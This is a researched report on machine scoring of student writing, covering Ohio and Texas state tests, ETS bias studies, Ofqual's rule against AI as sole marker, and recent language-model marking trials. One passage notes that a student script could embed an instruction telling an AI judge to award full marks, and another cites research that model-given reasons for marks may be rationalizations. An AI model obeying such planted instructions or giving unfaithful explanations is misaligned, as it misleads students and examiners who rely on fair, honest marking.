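Ohio began machine scoring several types of test question in 2015 and extended it to every grade and subject in spring 2018. The Ohio Department of Education's *FAQs about Ohio's State Tests* promised results one to three weeks earlier than originally scheduled. In March 2018 the state superintendent, Paolo DeMaria, and a testing official, Brian Roget, told the state school board that computers were fully grading about 75 percent of the tests. DeMaria expected the change to make scoring more consistent and eventually save money, according to the Cleveland newspaper report of the meeting quoted in *OH: Computers Are Grading Essays* (2018), a post on the blog Curmudgucation.

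The department had not announced the change, which came to light because districts noticed odd results, mainly a large number of third graders with zeros on the writing part of their reading test. Ohio used that test to help decide whether a child could move up to fourth grade. The affected districts included Columbus, the state's largest, whose chief accountability officer, Machelle Kline, learned that the engine treated copying the wording of the question as plagiarism, even though teachers often tell children to begin by restating the question. Jon Cohen of AIR blamed copying from the reading passage, which left little original writing to score. The education blogger Joanne Jacobs quotes both explanations, which could both be true. The published accounts do not give a reliable number of affected students.

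According to *Ohio's State Tests* (2018), a one-page explanation from the Ohio Department of Education, an answer got a zero if less than 30 percent of it was the student's own writing, if it had fewer than 15 words, or if it mostly repeated itself.

Under the 30 percent rule, a couple of words can decide whether an answer gets a zero. Suppose a third grader restates a 20-word question, quotes 30 words from the passage and adds 20 words of her own. Her own words make up 20 of 70, or 29 percent, so she gets a zero. If she adds two more words, her share rises to 22 of 72, or 31 percent, and the engine scores the answer on the normal scale, which goes up to 10. Children had been taught to support their answers with evidence from the text, so those who followed that advice most literally risked a zero.

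The state reported that about a thousand tests had gone back for checking and that it had rescored only one. This suggests that the software applied the rule correctly, but it doesn't show that the rule was a good one, because anyone checking a zero against the same 30 percent limit would usually have confirmed it.

Utah used the same threshold in the same school year, and AIR ran both states' tests. Utah promised that a person would read a flagged student's essay before it got the lowest score, but Ohio did not mention such a step in its explanation. A human reader could have noticed that a whole class had copied the question because its teacher had said to, though that reader would not necessarily have scored the essays more generously.

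DeMaria had called the research on machine scoring "compelling", but it did not cover the decision that parents and teachers were complaining about. The state legislature's Joint Education Oversight Committee pointed out in a review that neither Shermis nor Perelman had reported how often people and machines agreed on "condition codes", the labels that explain why an answer received no score. The committee added that these codes might raise the published agreement rates by removing ambiguous answers on which people and machines would have disagreed.

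Shermis sat on the technical committee that advised Ohio's education department. He told the legislature's reviewers that most of the answers flagged for copying seemed to come from third graders, who might have learned copying as a routine from their teachers. He added that some companies' software could warn students about copying while they were still writing. Such warnings would probably have prevented many of the zeros. The reviewers also noted that Ohio's third-grade and end-of-course tests were high-stakes, the kind for which Shermis had advised keeping human scorers. Ohio had used two human scorers for every written answer on its old graduation test.

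The Ohio Department of Education's *Ohio's Machine-Scoring Process* describes fairly extensive safeguards. People scored 2,500 field-test answers to a question twice, and a third scorer settled every difference. AIR trained the engine on 2,000 of these answers and tested it on the other 500. During live testing, people also scored the first 500 answers and 25 percent of answers over the whole testing period, and districts could ask for a rescore. One weakness is that AIR adjusted the engine if it found discrepancies in the 500 test answers. After such an adjustment, good results on those answers were no longer independent evidence of the engine's accuracy.

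English teachers at Shaker Heights High School, near Cleveland, sent the superintendent an open letter in September 2018, which Ravitch (2018) reprinted in *Ohio English Teachers Protest Computer Graded Tests*. They had received a guide to preparing students for machine scoring, which another district had written in consultation with the state. It warned that a writer could not assume a machine would understand "communicative intent". The teachers found it humiliating for students to write without a human reader. They also quoted a state official who defended machine scoring as a way to return results faster and as "the only way to get to adaptive testing", in which the computer chooses later questions based on a student's earlier answers.

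The teachers offered to score the essays themselves at no extra cost. Students would have had a human reader, but the state could hardly have accepted the offer for these tests. Teachers would have been scoring their own students on a test used to judge schools, and reading hundreds of extra essays would have added to their work. An academic who had explained machine scoring to the state board called it highly accurate and "a huge cost saver for Ohio taxpayers" in a letter to the Sidney Daily News replying to another critic. He argued that the tests revealed differences between students but did not cause them. That is a reasonable defense of testing, but it does not apply to a zero caused by a copying rule.

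The main change was that, from spring 2018, districts could see the code behind each zero. The rule remained, and the Ohio Department of Education's *Machine Scoring Questions and Answers* (2026) still gives the 30 percent limit. It also says that a person reviews answers with aspects the engine does not recognize. When Texas began machine scoring, the union Texas AFT cited Ohio's zeros as a warning.

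### Differences between groups of students

The disputes in Utah and Ohio produced no public data on whether the engines were biased against some groups of students. The best early evidence comes from ETS, which had both human and machine scores for large numbers of GRE and TOEFL essays.

ETS researchers usually report the gap for a group in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\text{group's average machine score} - \text{group's average human score}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

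In a framework published in 2012, ETS researchers recommended investigating any group for which this gap exceeded 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. That is about a tenth of a point on the GRE's six-point scale if the standard deviation is about one point.

Some gaps were far larger. In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (2012), Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali found that e-rater and human scores were very similar for most gender, ethnic and national groups. The notable exceptions included test takers from mainland China, whom e-rater scored higher than humans did, and African Americans, whom it scored lower. For test takers from mainland China, the gap on GRE issue essays was roughly five times the limit. In the Vice article, Feathers reviewed ETS's research and reported that e-rater had also, at various times, underscored speakers of Arabic, Spanish and Hindi, and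 that attempts to correct the problem had not eliminated it.

Ramineni and David Williamson, both of ETS, looked for causes in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (2018). Using statistical analysis and a human review of essays, they found that human readers seemed to follow conditional rules. A reader might decide, for example, that an essay with no clear position cannot earn more than a 3, however fluent it is. E-rater instead added up weighted features, so length and sophisticated vocabulary could compensate for the missing position. If essays from one country tend to be long and polished but weakly argued, this difference alone will produce a gap between human and machine scores for that country.

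Feathers reported that essay length and vocabulary helped explain the high scores of test takers from mainland China, and that the machine gave African American test takers low marks for grammar, style and organization. E-rater's measure of organization was closely related to essay length.

It is tempting to conclude from such gaps that the engine is biased, but they do not show this on their own. Suppose a group's essays have a true average quality $q$. The engine's average for the group is $q$ plus its bias, $b_M$, and the human average is $q$ plus the human bias, $b_H$. Subtracting one from the other gives

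$$(q + b_M) - (q + b_H) = b_M - b_H$$

Subtracting the human score from the engine's score cancels out the essay's true quality, so the gap doesn't show which score is wrong. A gap of half a point could mean that the engine is half a point too generous, that people are half a point too harsh, or something in between. Readers of the Chinese essays may have correctly recognized memorized passages that e-rater rewarded. They may also have become suspicious of stock phrases and marked down some students who had written their own essays.

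Even when machine and human scores for a group nearly match, both can be too low. If human scorers grade the group too harshly, an engine trained on their scores can learn to do the same, provided something in the text distinguishes that group's essays.

To find out which score is biased, researchers need evidence from outside the comparison. They could ask several experts to reread essays from the group without seeing either score, or check which score better predicts the group's later coursework, as Powers and colleagues did for GRE applicants in general. Neither method is perfect, since both the rereading and the coursework grades depend on human judgment.

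The gaps are also hard to remove one at a time. When a regression fits weights to human scores, its errors average zero over the whole training set. If it scores a group that wrote 10 percent of the essays half a point too high, it must score everyone else about 0.06 points too low on average. Brent Bridgeman of ETS told Feathers that an adjustment to help a group in one country would probably hurt a group in another.

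How much this affects students depends on whether a person also scores the essay. On the GRE from 2008, if the engine and a human reader differed by more than half a point, a second person scored the essay and the engine's score did not count. In a state where the engine is the only scorer for most essays, those essays keep the engine's score even when a human reader would have differed by as much.

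The question also applies to newer engines. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias in Essay Scoring?*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a generative model from OpenAI, to score a public collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays and, separately, to infer each writer's gender and whether English was the writer's first language. It could often detect a non-native speaker, and its scores for non-native speakers were further from the human scores when it had identified them correctly. The model may mark these writers down because of their background, but essays with more language errors are presumably both easier to identify as non-native and harder to score, which could produce the same pattern.

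ACARA's samples were too small for subgroup analysis, but testing organizations have begun to do it. ACT (2026) includes one in its technical report on CRASE5, a later version of the engine that Australia tested.

### Competitions for the national test

The federal government was more open than most states about its interest in machine scoring. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) runs NAEP, which tests samples of students to compare states and track progress over time, and doesn't report results for individual students. By early 2018 Shermis had completed a study for NCES in which engines from ETS and Pearson scored NAEP answers. He told Ohio's legislative reviewers that the results were "even better" than in the Hewlett demonstration.

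NCES then held an open competition on scoring answers to reading questions in 2021 and another on mathematics in 2023. In the reading competition, entrants could build a separate model for each question or a general one for questions it had not been trained on. NCES also asked them to explain how their models worked and to analyze whether the models were fair to different groups of students. The Hewlett study had included no comparable analysis of fairness.

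Lorié and Dadey report that all the winners in reading and all but one of the entries in mathematics used large language models. NCES had asked for explanations, but scores from these models are the hardest to trace.

NCES averages the NAEP scores of thousands of students, so random errors in individual scores largely cancel out. An engine too unreliable to decide whether a child moves up to fourth grade might therefore still be good enough for a national average. But if an engine consistently scored one group too high or too low, averaging would not remove the error, which would appear in the published results as a difference in achievement. If NCES switched from people to such an engine between two tests, that group could seem to have suddenly improved or fallen behind.

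## 2020 to 2026: England forbids a machine as sole marker

England's best-known dispute over an exam algorithm was about adjusting teachers' grades, not scoring essays. In 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic stopped students from sitting GCSEs, the national exams at 16, and A levels, the exams at 18 that largely decide university places. Teachers instead proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, which regulates the exam boards, used a statistical model to adjust those grades and keep each school's results close to those of earlier years.

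If 10 percent of a school's chemistry students usually earned an A*, the model gave an A* to roughly the top 10 percent of the teachers' ranking, with some allowance for the students' earlier exam results. An exceptional student at a school with no history of top grades could easily miss out. The model lowered about two in five of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. After protests, the government let students have their teachers' grades, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Unlike an essay-scoring engine, the model did not assess what students wrote, because there were no exam answers in 2020.

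Ofqual had been quite enthusiastic about machine scoring a few months earlier. Its January blog post, *Exploring the potential use of AI in marking* (2020), begins with a study in which AI matched two doctors at breast cancer screening. Ofqual launched a competition for AI specialists, and Tes' *Ofqual could use AI to mark papers* (2020) reported that it would use GCSE English language scripts. Entrants would train systems on marked essays, and Ofqual would test them on others. According to Schools Week, Ofqual hoped to study AI next as a second marker or as a way to monitor human markers. Raconteur, a business publication, reports that the row over grades put the study on hold.

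It is harder to show that the row led to Ofqual's later rule against machines as sole markers. Ofqual (2024) gives several reasons for the rule, and the grade algorithm is not among them. The wording behind the rule also seems to be older than the row, since Williamson cites a 2017 version of Ofqual's conditions that already required consistent marking "regardless of the identity of the Assessor". Tes reported that Jo Saxton, a former chief regulator, said sole marking by AI was "miles away" because AI was much less accurate than people, a reason that does not depend on the events of 2020.

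Williamson cites the row in a January 2026 working paper as evidence that people react strongly when a regulator changes how students get their grades. The row probably delayed Ofqual's research and made its officials more careful about public trust, but they would probably have adopted the rule anyway.

### A marker must be a person

In September 2023 Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations (the exam boards and other bodies that issue regulated qualifications) to say that using AI as the sole marker of students' work does not comply with its conditions. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* (2023), a notice from one of these bodies, quotes the definition of an assessor on which this depends: "A person who undertakes marking or the review of marking." Ofqual's conditions require assessors to apply the marking criteria accurately and consistently.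 Software is not a person, so when it alone decides a mark, no assessor has applied the criteria.

The rule covers about 11 million certificates a year from some 240 organisations. It also applies when a school or college marks its own students' work for a regulated qualification. It does not cover mock exams or ordinary classwork, which teachers can mark however they like.

Besides the definition, Ofqual cited a "precautionary principle", because bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marking unfair. It exempted computer-based marking in which human experts have set fixed rules and the software cannot adapt beyond them. A program that gives a point for "oxygen" is therefore acceptable even though nobody reads the answer, because experts have exercised their judgment in advance by deciding which answers and misspellings to accept.

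A feature-based engine is hard to classify because people choose its features and its weights stay fixed after training, but software rather than an expert sets those weights. The ban seems to cover it, and Ofqual would probably say so.

The word "sole" leaves a larger gap. The table applies the rule to arrangements from other countries and from Ofqual's own examples.

| Arrangement | Position under Ofqual's rule |
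|---|---|
| Fixed rules written by experts mark short answers | Allowed, because Ofqual does not count this as AI |
| A person marks, and the engine flags large differences for another person (the GRE from 2008) | Allowed, as quality assurance |
| The final mark averages a person's mark and the engine's | Unclear |
| The engine marks most essays and people mark a share (Texas) | Forbidden |

Williamson writes in one place that AI as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply, which goes further than the 2023 letter. She also says that how much human involvement is needed is a key question regulators have yet to answer. Legal researchers she cites argue that a machine has still made the decision if a person approves it without checking. On that view, a board could not satisfy the rule just by having someone sign off on the machine's marks.

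### What AQA tried

Ofqual encourages exam boards to use AI to check human marking and to train markers. AQA, England's largest board, has published the most about its trials. AQA (2023) named unreliability, bias and low explainability as problems that researchers had to address, and around the same time the board warned that AI was "no good" at marking high-stakes exams. It was more hopeful about using AI to check human markers' work.

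Scharaschkin, who directs AQA's assessment research, describes the method in *The role of AI in educational assessment* (2024). Software first turned scanned handwriting into text. AQA then fine-tuned BERT, a language model older and much smaller than those behind chatbots, on past answers and their marks. It used the model to predict the marks that senior examiners had given to other answers.

| Marks available | Exact agreement with senior examiner | Within one mark |
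|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | At least 80% | 100% |
| 6 | At least 65% | At least 80% |

These are short answers, some from GCSE biology, rather than essays. Scharaschkin doesn't report how often ordinary examiners matched the senior ones on the same questions, so we can't tell from the figures whether the model was better or worse than the people it was meant to check.

A model this accurate would be poor at finding individual marking mistakes. Suppose it matches the senior examiner on 80 percent of answers, an ordinary marker does so on 85 percent, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 answers, the marker would be right and the model wrong on 170, and the reverse on 120, so most of the disagreements would be false alarms. But AQA mainly wanted to find markers whose marking was unusual overall, which is easier. Over several hundred answers the model's random errors largely cancel out,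 so a marker who is consistently half a mark harsher than colleagues will stand out.

AQA planned to repeat the exercise on live data from the summer 2024 exams. Tes (2024) reported that this would be purely for research and would not change any student's marks. AQA does not seem to have published the outcome.

AQA also asked examiners to judge AI-written feedback for students. They found that it reflected the mark scheme decently but was not always accurate, and often did little more than restate the scheme. In one case the feedback implied that three ideas would earn three marks, although the question called for a judgment of overall quality. *Exploring the feasibility of using Generative AI to emulate teacher feedback* (Tupling, Howarth and colleagues, 2025) describes how AQA has since explored feedback on GCSE English with Imperial College London.

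### Ofqual's argument, and the replies to it

In January 2026 Ofqual set out its thinking at length. Its chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, said that the technology "still makes mistakes", as Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* reported, and was unsuitable as the main marker of exams. Williamson's working paper appeared at about the same time. Put together from her paper and two shorter articles, the case has five premises:

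1. Marking extended answers takes human judgment.
2. Students must be able to learn why they got a mark, and to challenge it.
3. Current models cannot reliably explain their marks.
4. Models may have picked up bias from their training data.
5. Qualifications keep their value only while the public trusts the marking.

Williamson distinguishes judgment, which involves deliberation, from "reckoning", which is closer to calculation. She takes academic judgment to be one mind's assessment of what another mind has produced, and she thinks current AI can only reckon. This makes the premise that machines cannot judge true more or less by definition, however good their marks are. The definition doesn't show that their marks are bad. Williamson herself accepts that established ways of evaluating engines do not require them to understand writing or to mark as people do.

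A human marker can handle an unexpected answer by understanding what it says, but software may have no comparable ability. In research that Williamson cites, engines built on BERT were more likely than an older engine to give undeserved marks to shuffled words, off-topic essays and nonsense written in complex language. This weakness is a good reason to involve people in marking, but researchers can test newer models for it.

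In Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), Handford and Williamson write that public trust depends on students being able to challenge a mark and have it reviewed. They worry that this would be harder if nobody could explain why a machine gave the mark.

But a student can challenge a mark without knowing how a machine arrived at it, because an examiner can read the answer, apply the mark scheme and replace the mark if it is wrong. A review of a human mark works in much the same way. The reviewer uses the script, the mark scheme and perhaps a few notes from the first marker to decide whether the mark is defensible, and does not need to know how the first marker reached it. Under Ofqual's rules, reviewers should correct errors but leave alone a mark that another examiner could reasonably have given.

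Being able to explain an engine's marks seems to matter much more for the students who do not appeal than for those who do. If an examiner misreads an answer, the board can correct it and recheck the other scripts that examiner marked. An engine that undermarks a correct but unusual answer has probably done the same to similar answers across the country. Williamson asks whether a board that could not explain such an error would need people to mark every script again. With a reliable explanation, it might be able to find the affected answers and re-mark only those.

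**Explanations.** Generative models readily write reasons for their marks, but the reasons need not describe how the model produced the mark. Williamson quotes researchers who warned that GPT-4's reasons might be rationalizations for decisions "actually grounded in biasing features". Separate tools can estimate which words affected a score, though specialists do not yet find their results satisfactory for marking. A board could not even be sure that a model had taken account of the whole answer, as Ofqual's conditions require. (It could check this particular worry, at least roughly, by deleting the second half of some answers and seeing whether the marks changed.)

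Psychologists have long known that people also give unreliable accounts of their own decisions. Zerilli and colleagues, whom Williamson cites, argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. Williamson answers with the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's argument that people make important decisions inside institutions that exist partly to correct individual failings. Examiners train together and mark practice scripts, and senior examiners monitor them, so the fallibility of one examiner does not justify using an opaque machine.

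This is a fair answer to the claim that people and machines are equally opaque, but it doesn't justify a permanent ban. A board could supervise an engine the same way, with senior examiners checking its marks every day and stopping it when the marks drifted.

A better reply to Ofqual is that experts can trace exactly how an older, feature-based engine produced a score, so the premise about explanations gives no reason to forbid one as sole marker. The rule still forbids it because of the other premises. In practice, England could hardly use such an engine for most exams, because boards have no marked answers to train it on. The explanations might also satisfy nobody, since "You lost marks because your words were too short" could be accurate and still be a good reason to stop using the engine.

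Ofqual relies largely on American evidence about bias. Johnson and Zhang asked GPT-4o to score essays and to predict the writers' race or ethnicity, and found that it was better at predicting ethnicity than scores. Bauckham (2026), in *Ofqual boss*, quotes their finding that the model appeared to treat groups differently, and argues that a "black box" could hide a systematic problem.

Human examiners can be biased too, and a gap between human and machine marks does not show which is wrong. A single engine is in one respect easier to investigate than thousands of examiners, because researchers can rerun it on any set of scripts. But until an exam board publishes results for different groups of students on English exams, Ofqual's caution about bias is reasonable.

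Bauckham writes that even a technically perfect system fails if people don't understand it or know who is responsible for its errors. There is some evidence that the public shares his caution. UKAuthority reported that in an Ofqual survey after the 2020 competition, 42 percent of respondents were happy for AI to check exam marking and 34 percent were not. Only 26 percent favored using it to do the marking, while 51 percent were against. Among teachers, 61 percent were against.

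Public trust in exam marking may depend partly on people not knowing how much examiners disagree. In August 2026 The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* reported research suggesting that many thousands of students would have passed if senior examiners had decided their grades. Presumably some others who passed would have failed. If so, the present system is less fair than many parents suppose, and protecting trust in it doesn't necessarily protect students. A regulator still can't ignore trust, because a grade is useful only if employers and universities accept it.

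Williamson also considers drawbacks that these premises leave out. Many examiners are teachers, who take what they learn from marking back into the classroom. An engine trained on one year's marks might keep applying that year's idea of good writing after teachers and examiners had changed theirs. Although a prompt is cheap to write, collecting evidence that its marks are valid is expensive, so a board might save less than it hoped.

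Williamson's conclusion is milder than the Ofqual blog post, which says that AI is "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. She writes that there are principled arguments for accepting machine marks in high-stakes exams, given the right conditions and safeguards, but that boards need evidence for each qualification. She thinks this will be easiest where a test sets similar tasks to similar people every year, as English-language tests do.

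The main weakness of her position is that she doesn't say what level of agreement, or what results for different groups, would persuade Ofqual to change its rule, so boards have no clear target. Her conclusions about AI markers also come from studies of GPT-4-generation models, which were already old when the paper appeared.

### Generative models as markers

Newer models have done much better on GCSE-style questions. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) tested them on 32,534 answers to 328 questions from mock exams in English language, mathematics and the sciences. Two qualified examiners had independently marked every answer. The researchers gave each model the question, the mark scheme, the student's answer and a one-line instruction to mark it, with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. For handwritten work, the model also received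 an image.

They then compared each model's average agreement with the two examiners to the examiners' agreement with each other. The table shows the best model in each subject.

| Subject | Best model | QWK: model and examiners | QWK: two examiners | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English language | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.14) |
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.04) |
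| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.06 (0.04 to 0.07) |

This comparison is fairer than the Hewlett study's because it measures both people and models against individual examiners' marks. The models had their largest advantage in English, where the examiners agreed least, even though essays are usually expected to be the hardest thing for a machine to mark. The models probably had this advantage because they lack personal quirks, which is also why Ellis Page's program outdid individual teachers in the 1960s.

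The English result rests on only 899 answers to eight questions, all typed, while most students in real GCSEs write by hand. Picking the best of several models after seeing the results slightly overstates the winner's performance, although Fox and colleagues found that models of all sizes reached the examiners' level in English. A more serious doubt is that the examiners may have been less consistent than those in live exams, who train together on each question and work under supervision. The paper describes the study's examiners as qualified but doesn't mention such training, and a model can beat examiners more easily when they agree less with each other. All three researchers work for Medly AI, whose mock exams supplied the answers.

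Some models also marked essays consistently more harshly than the examiners did. Boards set grade boundaries after marking, so this would matter little if one model marked every script, but a great deal if people marked some scripts and the model marked the rest.

Running a model to mark 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120, so the price is unlikely to stop an exam board from using one. The study is the kind of evidence Williamson asks for, with relevant questions and students of about the right age. But it reports no results by gender, ethnicity or first language, and it can't show how students would write if they knew a machine would decide their grade.

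Results elsewhere are much worse, including those Corsi and colleagues got from leading models of the same year on undergraduate psychology assignments. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* also included GCSE questions, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers to its exam and curriculum questions, so it provides little evidence of how well a model would mark real students. Detailed GCSE mark schemes may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because the creative-writing question in the Medly study used broad descriptions of quality, much like a university rubric.

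### AI judges

No More Marking, the company run by Daisy Christodoulou and Chris Wheadon, has stopped asking models for marks. As No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?* explains, it now shows a model two pieces of writing and asks which is better, thousands of times over. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* describes the method, which the company had long used with human judges. An algorithm combines all the decisions into a single scale. In the standard statistical model for such comparisons, each script has a quality value, and the chance that a judge prefers script A to script B depends on the difference between their values, $a$ and $b$:

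$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

If A and B are equally good, the chance that a judge prefers A is 50 percent. If judges prefer A three times out of four, A is about 1.1 units higher. The software finds the values that best fit all the decisions.

People still make a tenth of the comparisons. No More Marking says this means a human sees every script twice, which would be true if each script were in about 20 comparisons. Human judges can then catch a script that contains an instruction to the AI to give it full marks, but they are much less able to correct a general bias in the AI's judgments. If the model rates polished but empty prose more highly than people do, this can affect 18 of a script's 20 comparisons.

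After a trial called CJ Lightning, Christodoulou and Wheadon wrote in a blog post that AI was "very good at judging student writing" and could save time, Schools Week reported. The company's agreement figures support the first claim, though it ran the trial itself. Under this method, a student who asks why an essay did badly can learn only that the judges preferred other essays, even when every judge is human.

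Schools can use AI judges for their own assessments. A GCSE board would find it harder to use them, because the AI would clearly be the primary marker, even though people make some of the decisions. No More Marking is nevertheless moving closer to GCSEs. According to its *Double Marker*, the company piloted a system for marking English mocks in 14 schools in June and July 2026 and signed up 50 schools for a second round in the autumn.

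### The rule since January 2026

Ofqual does not appear to have changed its rule. *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), official guidance from June 29, says that examiners, who average 20 years' teaching experience, mark all written exams. Ofqual wrote about AI again on November 18 in its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), which concerns coursework and the misuse of wearable technology.

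## 2023 to 2026: Texas and the districts that asked for rescoring

Texas began machine scoring STAAR, its main school test, because its legislature wanted students to write more. House Bill 3906, a 2019 law, capped multiple-choice questions at 75 percent of the test's points, starting in the 2022–23 school year. The redesigned test has an essay in every grade from third grade up, and six to seven times as many constructed responses as the old one. According to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), the 2024 tests produced about 15.8 million constructed responses, and state law gave the Texas Education Agency 21 days to score them and report the results to districts.

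The Texas Education Agency estimated that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many scorers and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. The commissioner of education, Mike Morath, told legislators that he would have to switch to machine scoring unless they gave him more money. They apparently did not, so the state switched without the legislature voting on it.

The saving reported so far is smaller. In May 2026 The Austin Chronicle put it at about $9.8 million net from 2023 to 2024, when the agency hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers than the roughly 15,000 it had hired the year before. An agency official had earlier given The Texas Tribune lower numbers, about 6,000 scorers in 2023 and fewer than 2,000 in 2024. Both sets of figures show a cut of about two-thirds, so the agency may have counted different groups of scorers. If the engine scored three-quarters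 of the 15.8 million answers, the original estimate works out to a saving of roughly $1.30 to $1.70 per machine-scored answer.

Cambium Assessment first built the engine from about 3,000 human-scored answers to each question. The engine scores every answer on the English-language tests, and people then score at least a quarter of them. People still score every answer on the Spanish version.

Officials first mentioned machine scoring to legislators in August 2022, announced it to test coordinators in the fall of 2023, and published a description that December, the same month the engine scored its first live STAAR answers. Cambium had already tried the engine on human-scored answers from spring 2023. It matched human scores at least as often as people matched each other, according to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts* (2024), a handout from one of the regional centers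 that support Texas school districts. But the Texas Education Agency did not post the full study until March 2024, after the engine was in use.

### The zeros

More students than before got zeros on their written answers in December 2023. The agency explained that most students who take STAAR in December are retaking it after a low score. That would explain why December's results were worse than the spring's, but not why zeros rose from one December to the next, since retakers presumably made up most of the group both times. It also doesn't fit Lewisville, a district near Dallas where some high school students follow a different schedule and take the test for the first time in December. Its superintendent, Lori Rapp, reported a "drastic increase" in zeros and could not tell whether the question or the engine was responsible.

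The agency's other explanation was that the rubric had changed. In December 2022 a student got a zero only for writing nothing. Under the new rubric, an answer with no coherent structure or evidence could also get a zero.

Districts had little opportunity to check the scores. The Texas Education Agency offered in a letter, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), to show test coordinators the essays that had received zeros. It would not discuss the scoring or take rescore requests at these viewings, because it might reuse the questions.

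Complaints grew after the spring 2024 tests. Stephanie Elizalde, the Dallas superintendent, said that 45 to 50 percent of her students, depending on the grade, had scored zero on their writing. The agency replied that even a "grammatically perfect" answer now got a zero if it was off topic (NBC DFW, *Superintendents question automated grading system, giving thousands of students zeros*).

The agency's technical report on those tests provides a good check on this claim. People and the engine both scored a random sample of about 30,000 to 42,000 essays at each level. The table shows how many received a zero for ideas.

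| Level | Zeros from people | Zeros from the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 | 27% | 26% |
| Grade 4 | 24% | 18% |
| Grade 5 | 47% | 38% |
| Grade 6 | 33% | 27% |
| Grade 7 | 21% | 20% |
| Grade 8 | 22% | 19% |
| English I | 32% | 28% |
| English II | 23% | 21% |

Human scorers gave more zeros than the engine at every level, so going back to human scoring that spring would have given these students more zeros. The rubric is therefore a much better explanation for the zeros than the engine. The same sample is fairly reassuring about bias. The agency compared machine and human essay scores for girls, boys, Black, Latino and white students, students from low-income families and students learning English. The average gap was never more than 0.04 standard deviations, well below the 0.10 at which ETS researchers recommend an investigation.

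But the comparison leaves out essays that the software automatically scored zero, mostly because they were very short or largely copied from the passage. These and the blank answers made up about 10 percent of all essays and nearly 16 percent in third grade. Most of them probably deserved a zero. But the Texas Education Agency had told districts in the March 2024 letter that answers with just a few words or mostly copied text went to trained human scorers, and its technical report shows that in the spring they did not. The agency may have changed the rule in between, but the report traces these routing decisions to data from spring 2023, before the letter.

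Human scoring had produced suspicious zeros too. In 2018, when people working for ETS scored the essays, about 157 students at George Ranch High School, near Houston, received zeros in English. The district's four other high schools had ten or fewer each. A local teacher who had scored state tests looked at copies and thought the essays were not much worse than others with higher scores. ETS and the agency were still investigating when The Texas Tribune reported the case. Two years earlier, ETS had wrongly given zeros to dozens of essays in Lewisville, one of many errors that led to a $5.7 million penalty against the company.

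The George Ranch zeros were easy to notice because they were concentrated in one school. An engine with a similar fault would probably make the mistake in every school at about the same rate, which would look much like a real fall in performance. Districts would have to find the errors one answer at a time, by asking for rescores.

### The rescoring record

A parent or district can ask for a person to rescore an answer. The agency may raise the score but does not lower it. If the score stays the same, whoever asked pays $50. A higher score always counts for the student, but it counts toward the district's rating only if the district made the request within a set period.

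*STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) gives the number of requests for the reading tests and the number of scores that rose in 2026. The 2025 figure comes from the News-Journal and is incomplete because the agency was still reviewing requests in late July.

| Spring tests | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | Not reported | |
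| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 by late July | 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | Over 13,300 | 21% |

Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that districts had rarely asked for rescores before, and that superintendents had learned about the process from each other and from the news. This would also explain why the share of successful requests fell. The first districts to ask presumably sent their most doubtful scores, and the average request became weaker as more districts sent more answers.

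Dallas did much to popularize asking for rescoring, but its figures are hard to reconcile with the state's. It reported sending about 4,600 items in 2024, when the state counted only 2,758 requests from all districts combined. Dallas and the state were probably counting different things. News-Journal described the 4,600 as answers, while Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* described them as tests. A STAAR reading test has three constructed responses, so 4,600 answers could come from as few as 1,534 tests. Dallas may also have included science and social studies, or tests taken at other times of year, which the state's figure leaves out. If the 2024 figure counts answers, it is not comparable with the 5,420 tests Dallas reported for 2025, and the district's requests grew much faster than the two numbers suggest.

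The success rates also differ slightly between reports. For 2024 they are 43 and 44 percent, probably because of rounding. For 2025, News-Journal reported 35 percent in July, and Government Technology reported nearly 40 percent in 2026. The later figure may include results that were pending in July. It may also cover only tests that the engine had scored, as Government Technology describes it.

If 65 percent of Dallas's 5,420 tests came back unchanged, the district owed about $176,000 in fees. If the same share came back unchanged statewide, Texas districts and parents owed about $2.6 million in 2026, at least an eighth of what the agency expected to save by using the engine. Dallas officials said the fee had limited how many tests they sent.

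Some fee is reasonable, because without one a district could submit every essay for rescoring. But the fee also makes a student's chance of a correction depend on whether somebody has the time to look for mistakes and the money to pay if the score doesn't change. Two students with the same essay and the same initial score can end up with different scores if only one student's district asks for rescores. Ben Jones, the principal of a Dallas high school where most students come from low-income families, doubted that parents there would risk $50 on a second opinion and was grateful that the district did it for them.

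### What the record can show

Districts choose which answers to send for rescoring, and rescoring can't lower a score, so Dallas's 35 percent isn't the engine's error rate.

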